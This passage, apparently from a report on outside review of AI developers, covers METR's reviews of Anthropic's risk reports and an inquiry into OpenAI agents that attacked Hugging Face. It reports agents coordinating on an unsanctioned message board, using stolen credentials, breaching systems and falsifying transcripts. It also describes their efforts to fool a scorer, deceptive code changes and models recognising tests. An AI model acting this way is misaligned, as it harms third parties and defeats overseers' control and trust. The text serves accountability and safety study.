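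### Four questions about a redaction

When Anthropic publishes a risk report with passages removed, METR may see the full version and comment on the removals. It has used the same four criteria since its review of Anthropic's pilot report in 2025.

- Scope: what kind of material has the company removed, and how much?
- Justification: do the reviewers agree with the reasons that the company gives publicly?
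- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the label, though it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have added operational security to the label. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have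 released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

As METR words it, the materiality question covers only the reviewers' disagreements with the company, so it could miss a redacted passage that had persuaded them to agree. METR partly addressed this gap by adding that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions overall.

Private correspondence seems to have mattered more than the five redactions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and several answers changed the review. In one case, METR had objected that Anthropic's report did not analyze why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than its predecessors. Anthropic privately explained the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers learn that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information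 out of its report.

A company can keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, by publishing only a summary of it. Unlike a redaction, a summary may not show readers where something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions to comment on. But that part of the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results.

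A reviewer who can compare the public and private versions of a report may also find differences in tone. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The two versions are consistent, but the public one is more reassuring.

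### Reading a statement that nothing important was removed

The Frontier Risk Report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This tells readers that people outside the companies saw the removed material and judged that METR's conclusions did not depend on it. Such a statement is stronger evidence when reviewers are also free to report that important material was removed, because readers learn little from reviewers who may report only good news.

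METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and the report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they hid. KSL reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

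A clean statement covers only the material that reached the reviewers, and it depends on the question they were asking. The companies may still have removed material, and the reviewers may not have seen everything they needed. Suppose a company removes a transcript in which an agent lies to an engineer about a failed test. If the report is about whether agents could run undetected for weeks, the reviewers might reasonably call the transcript unimportant. A researcher who studies deception would consider it important but wouldn't know it existed.

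A list of what was left out helps with this last problem. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a staff member, told readers online that it omitted details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. Readers had to take that on trust, but anyone interested in the model's reasoning now knew there was more of it and could ask OpenAI for it.

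### The case for secrecy, and its price

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show competitors how to go faster, and so worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because a report warning that AI development is accelerating dangerously would undermine its own purpose if it taught other developers how to accelerate.

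Publishing a full account of how an agent got past a company's monitoring could help attackers, and perhaps later models, do it again. Companies may also share more with reviewers they trust to keep it confidential. The CCRC makes the same argument about the police and the courts. Reviewers who hold such secrets become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

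Outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction McCandlish's argument justifies. McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A passage that would help a competitor may also embarrass the company or worry investors, and a redaction looks the same whichever reason is behind it. One person familiar with the access negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Redacting such information to protect the secret also weakens the public's evidence about the risk.

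Secrecy also weakens a referral-only body more than it would weaken a regulator. A regulator can act on evidence that the public never sees, but a referral-only body has to persuade someone else to act, which is much harder if it can't show its evidence.

AI reviewers could borrow from how American accident law handles trade secrets. The NTSB may publish a trade secret when this is necessary to protect health and safety. It normally gives the owner notice and a chance to object first, but the decision is the NTSB's. At Anthropic, the company makes the decision, although METR can argue for publication.

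Reviewers could also produce two versions of a report, a complete one for the decision-maker and a redacted one for the public. The EU's panel already has a secure channel for sending alerts and supporting evidence to the AI Office. The complete version would help a regulator decide whether a developer's response was good enough, but it would not help much when the decision-maker is the developer, which already has the evidence.

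## Checking an incident report against the record

A developer that reports an incident is describing its own accident, but reviewers who have obtained the records can check the description against them. Transport investigators have spent decades working out how to do this, and their method can be summarized in six steps.

1. Fix the scope: decide which events, dates and questions the inquiry covers.
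2. Secure the record: collect logs, recordings and physical evidence before anyone can lose or alter them.
3. Rebuild the timeline: put the events in order, often from clocks that disagree.
4. Test the explanations: work out what else would be true if an explanation were right, and look for it.
5. Separate findings from inference: show readers where the records end and the investigators' judgement begins.
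6. Recommend: propose changes that would have prevented the accident or made it less serious.

Mistakes in the early steps carry forward. Investigators can't test an explanation against records from a week they agreed not to examine.

### Probable cause, kept apart from blame

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the NTSB looks for one or more "probable causes" of an accident and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents or limit their effects. It can therefore settle on the best-supported explanation without proving it to the standard of a criminal court.

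The NTSB separates fact-finding from analysis. Its investigators have first right to the wreckage, according to the federal regulations reprinted on CustomsMobile. The head of each working group then writes a factual report, and the companies in the group check its accuracy before it goes into a public file. Those companies do not help analyse the evidence or write the final report, according to the NTSB's description of *The Party System*. The board's five members vote on the probable cause (*Post Accident Guidance*, 2024).

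Suppose a cargo plane runs off the end of a wet runway. Investigators find that it landed 400 metres too far along and that a mechanic had fitted a brake valve backwards. From these findings, they calculate that the plane would have stopped in time if the valve had been fitted correctly. That is an inference, and another engineer could dispute it while accepting the findings. The investigators might then recommend a valve that fits only one way. An inquiry into blame might look no further than the mechanic's mistake, and the next mechanic could repeat it.

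The regulations in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with no opposing parties, and rule out using them to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. One practical reason is that mechanics who expect a lawsuit have an incentive to say little. Federal law also bars the use of the board's final report in lawsuits for damages.

This separation can put victims' families at a disadvantage, because the board's ban on lawyers includes theirs, and dismantling an engine may destroy evidence they need. According to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, courts have upheld the rule because the board's job is to find the probable cause, not to decide who must pay. The families' lawyers can get the factual material later.

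### Three researchers at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research followed most of the six steps, on a small scale, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026.

OpenAI set a date range of 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read came from 7 July or later. The Indian Express reported that they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had the right to redact, but not to redact the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI paid no fee, but METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

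The agreement set seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their main actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions that METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

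OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data it had given them.

| Visit | Evidence available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The main kinds of message and reasoning, but with most of the attack probably missing |
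| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A detailed chronology, and how the agents organised themselves |

During their second visit, the researchers tested how much was missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a search simple enough for the researchers to understand and check.

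In the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The test could not detect messages that agents had sent by other routes. METR found some of those and judged them to be a small minority.

METR would have published a much poorer account without the second and third visits. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day in the building. A referral-only body that had accepted the first batch of transcripts as complete might have confidently given a wrong description of the attack.

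The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the current time, and estimated the times in between. They checked an early version of the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. METR considers most of the estimates accurate, though less so where an agent rarely saw the time.

OpenAI had more influence over the report than the NTSB allows a manufacturer. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the researchers corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They had given OpenAI a private version with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases, so readers can at least tell which words are the agents' own.

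### What the agents did

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

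The incident began with tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and they began searching together after one of them set up the main message board on 8 July. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and the attack grew quickly the next day. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

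METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in, although agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though three to six briefly considered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

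The agents also falsified parts of the record. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases it saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving an automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people. METR could not rule out subtler changes. The second step of an inquiry is therefore harder than after most air accidents, because the agents under investigation were able to change some of the evidence.

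### A different motive

The inquiry's biggest correction to the public account was about why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI said that its models had been looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, more than two days before the main attack.

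The agents already had the answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each one. METR and Redwood told Fortune's Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

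This is an example of the fourth step. If the agents had mainly been trying to get answers, their effort should have fallen once they could produce them, but it grew. The timeline therefore supports METR's explanation without relying on what the agents wrote about their motives. This is useful because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

In its own report, OpenAI agrees with the researchers that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to keep attacking after they had the right answer, but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so nobody had reconciled the two accounts.

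The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better could help if agents break into websites to steal them, but it would have done little to stop these agents, which already had the answers. Removing impossible tasks, or training agents to report them and stop, looks more promising. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

OpenAI's report had disappointed Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he wrote that the outside report was far more alarming and matched long-standing predictions about AI more closely than he had thought possible.

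### When AI models read the evidence

Three people could not read the evidence in six days. Semafor estimates that the transcripts contain about as much text as 10,000 novels, or nearly eight for each agent. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers themselves warned that this could weaken the investigation (Billy Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

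Some of the weaknesses were ordinary errors. One AI reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the researchers didn't have time to read all of it.

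Bias was harder to correct. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. An AI reader's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the summary, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

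METR also could not rule out that its AI readers had deliberately deceived it. It noticed no specific lie, but was not confident it would have caught one. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents during the attack, and METR worried that reading about that cooperation might encourage the model to do so again.

Even honest AI readers can produce very different numbers when their instructions change. Using a strict definition, they found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser definitions, some of which included other attempts to interfere with the scoring. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a newspaper could quote either as the finding.

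These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The count of messages comes from the board itself, and ordinary text searches can show when an agent first used it. Judgements about motive, deception and how well the agents cooperated depend much more on the AI readers' summaries. METR thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

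Reviewers can estimate how much their AI readers miss by having people read a random sample of the record. Suppose people read 500 passages and find deception in 20, and the AI readers had flagged 14 of those 20. The AI readers are then catching about 70% of cases, so if they flagged 210 passages in the whole record, all correctly, the true number is probably closer to 300. Repeating the search with another developer's model would also help, since the two models may make different mistakes.

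### The week after the attack

The researchers' dates ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI, the agents attacked the company's own systems between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A third model took part in the later stages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discloses that it was an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model at the time.

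OpenAI told METR that it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and METR's transcripts support the second date. OpenAI also says that the activity against its own systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

These boundaries are sensible for an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but an inquiry into how far OpenAI had lost control of its agents would also need to cover the final week, which was perhaps the worst. The boundaries also weaken the evidence from the days before that week. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them change or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, but could not check because it had no transcripts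 from those days.

The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's response to earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The public knows about them because OpenAI disclosed them, but no outsider has published an account of why the test continued. The responders could probably explain their advice best, and they would speak more freely to an investigator who was not trying to assign blame.

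OpenAI's remedies were also outside the inquiry's scope, so it did not reach the sixth step. The company says it has better isolated its test environments, restricted internet access, and begun monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

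That estimate may be right, but it concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied closely. The company had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors for its review of past training and tests. If it also used those lessons to improve the monitors it now runs, they should do well on this incident and may do worse on the next. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood did not test whether the remedies would work.

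Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, criticised these limits although his own chief scientist had worked on the inquiry. He told The Indian Express that the inquiry had covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that AI companies often ignore safety practices well established elsewhere. Outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also want to protect intellectual property, and Khlaaf saw no reason AI companies could not allow the same.

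An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. That is a fair defence of having an outside inquiry, but it does not address Shlegeris's point about the missing week.

METR acknowledges some of these criticisms in its report, which came out before they were made. It lists the excluded topics and admits that not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions on the seven questions, and it praises OpenAI for sharing more data when asked and for bringing in outsiders early.

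### Looking for the root cause

METR had asked for a much deeper inquiry in its July blog post. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes.

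The Hugging Face inquiry covered much of the first part and almost none of the second. It also lacked most of the access that METR had proposed.

| Access METR proposed | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the main model, and said its own researchers could not use it either |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | Most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
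| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

OpenAI looked for causes in training. In one run that contributed to the main model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI wrote that this "may have contributed" to the attack. The caution is appropriate, because two things can increase together during training without one causing the other.

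An ablation test, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see what changes, could help settle the question. In a simplified version, OpenAI would train two copies of a model from the same starting point but leave the rewarded probing out of one copy's training. It would then give each copy 1,000 impossible tasks in a sealed environment. If the ordinary copy tried to break out 40 times and the other only twice, the rewarded probing would look like a major cause. If the other copy tried 38 times, OpenAI would need to look for other causes, and a fix aimed at those rewards would probably fail.

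Such tests are expensive for the largest models, and a smaller copy may behave differently. Locking away the main model was a reasonable precaution after an attack, but it also prevented the most direct experiments. An investigator could ask for supervised access to the model in a sealed environment, which would carry some risk and need the company's help.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner. The NTSB similarly publishes a preliminary report, usually about a month after a major accident. It gives the facts so far but no probable cause, and the investigation then continues.

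## Testing a safety-case claim

Reviewers of an incident can check a company's account against records, but a safety case consists mostly of predictions, so its reviewers have to judge whether the evidence justifies them. More companies are starting to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, announced that the company had introduced them and would require a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

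### One claim in six steps

Suppose a developer wants pharmacies to let its AI model approve repeat prescriptions, and claims that the model is safe for this job. The developer has two pieces of evidence. In a trial of 3,000 past requests, the model approved nothing dangerous. Separate software also checks each approval against a list of harmful drug combinations and catches nine in ten dangerous approvals.

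1. Restate the claim so that evidence could count against it. "Safe" is too vague to test. After some correspondence, the developer settles on this: with no pharmacist checking, fewer than one request in 10,000 will end in a dangerous approval.
2. List the assumptions. The pharmacies must use the same version of the model that took the trial. The requests in the trial must resemble the ones pharmacies receive. Each patient's record must show every drug the patient takes. The developer had written down only the assumption about versions.
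3. Check each piece of evidence. The reviewer rereads a sample of the trial results and finds them accurate. But when nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 requests that is one in 1,000, ten times the rate in the claim. Only 60 of the requests were dangerous ones, so the model had just 60 chances to make the mistake.
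4. Look for reasons the argument could fail. A pharmacist tells the reviewer that hospitals often start patients on new drugs and are slow to inform the pharmacy. Every patient in the trial had a complete record.
5. Ask whether the conclusion follows. The developer reasons that at most one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past the model and a tenth of those get past the software, which makes one in 10,000. This multiplication works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If a drug is missing from the record, neither can see it.
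6. State the remaining doubt, and what would reduce it. The reviewer accepts a rate of one in 1,000 or better for patients with complete records, and finds no evidence about patients who have just left hospital. A trial ten times as large would test the claimed rate. Pharmacists could check the hospital patients themselves.

### Unsupported claims that may be true

The reviewer has shown that the argument does not support its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false or that the model is dangerous. The true rate of dangerous approvals might be one in 50,000, and a larger trial might show this. The two findings call for different responses. The developer can address an unsupported conclusion by collecting more evidence or claiming less, whereas pharmacies should stop using the model if the reviewer finds a dangerous approval in every 500 requests.

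A referral-only body has to make clear exactly what it has found, because someone else will act on the finding. A developer may read "unsupported" as "nobody found a problem", while the developer's critics may read it as "unsafe".

METR gives each claim three separate grades: one for how clearly and fully the developer presents the evidence, one for the reasoning, and one for whether METR agrees. It also grades each problem it finds as minor, significant or critical, but calls a problem critical only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion. A very weak argument can therefore avoid the worst grade if METR knows from other sources that the conclusion is true. In May 2026 METR called Anthropic's evidence on one subject inadequate but recorded no critical issues, so a reader who looked only for critical issues would have missed the main finding. Grading the argument as if no outside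 evidence existed would solve this.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic chooses to have its risk reports reviewed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it plans to handle dangerous capabilities, provides for a report every three to six months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy says only that Anthropic will work towards a practice of seeking public outside review.

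| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's access | Verdict | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, an internal review, written and spoken answers | Agreed | Revised passages about training; added details about the models |
| March 2026 | Risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers | Agreed, with two major objections | Wrote a revised version, which METR expected it to publish |
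| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Unpublished details of a staff survey and of internal monitoring | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected it to correct its account of the survey |
| November 2026 | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two; the risk is low | Private report, 11 weeks of access to internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed the risk was low in July, but found the acceleration understated | Announced five days later that it had met its threshold; METR's influence is unclear |

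A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described nine ways sabotage by such a model might lead to catastrophe, from poisoning the training data of later models to corrupting decisions inside a major government. It then gave three general reasons to think that Opus 4 posed little danger, including that the model was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes.

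METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how a reviewer can test assumptions. METR listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

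Part of the evidence that Opus 4 had no hidden aims came from its written reasoning, which is less trustworthy if training has put pressure on what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no power to demand any of this. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, a few of them new.

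### Relying on the absence of incidents

By March 2026 the model under review was the considerably more capable Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of its four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not analysed deeply enough how this affected the results. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

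Anthropic's automated scan of its training tasks for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of them. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that staff had looked over the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. This largely satisfied METR. Anthropic also disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

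METR also said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence, but a safety case used to decide whether to release a model can't include it, because the model has not yet been in public use.

It also depends on people noticing incidents. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting them, so that its claims to have found none would be more convincing. In March, when METR weighed the absence of known incidents, Anthropic had not yet found the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and happened in a test rather than in public use, so METR's conclusion may well stand.

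### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 report also covered the risk that a model might automate scientific research, including AI research. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey in detail.

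The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk.

Five people at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them had in fact never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation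 than in a survey. The survey also introduced its main question as one about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low estimates.

METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could speed up research enormously, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results, while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely, but wanted an argument for it.

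METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of outside evidence, including months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. In the corrected account, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not directly answered. The corrections removed one significant issue and one minor one from METR's list, but they did not address the wording of the question or the gap in the argument. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

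Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. It covers acceleration as well as full automation. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, but Anthropic had other reasons to look at acceleration by then, since its models were writing most of its code.

### When several reasons share a weakness

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic's August report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they had only the company's internal report to work from. They questioned the method but agreed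 that the risk was low, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates the problem as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" overall.

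Four results that each give modest support to a safety claim can together give strong support, but only if each could be wrong independently of the others. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model has a problem, and each result is three times as likely if the model doesn't have the problem as if it does. If the results are independent, they cut the chance to about 0.3%. If one cause could make all four look good, such as models behaving better when they recognise a test, they are worth little more than one result, and the chance is nearer 8%. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the results share such a cause.

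### Slightly less than two

In the August report, Anthropic also claimed that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI crosses this threshold when it speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

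The public claim was consistent with Anthropic's private estimate, but METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Reviewers who check only whether a claim is true and supported would have missed this problem, because the fault was in the impression the claim gave.

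On the same day, 5 November, METR published its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Anthropic had shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staffing data and internal analyses, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

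Part of the evidence was a single score combining results from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Employees using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated such statements cautiously, as it had in May.

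The philosopher Toby Ord read the test scores differently. One of the recent models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and large runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord put the acceleration at about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR had also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of models, and nearly always got an answer close to two.

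Both points are fair. An acceleration of 1.4 would be within METR's broad range but well short of the threshold, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold on its current performance. The answer depends largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

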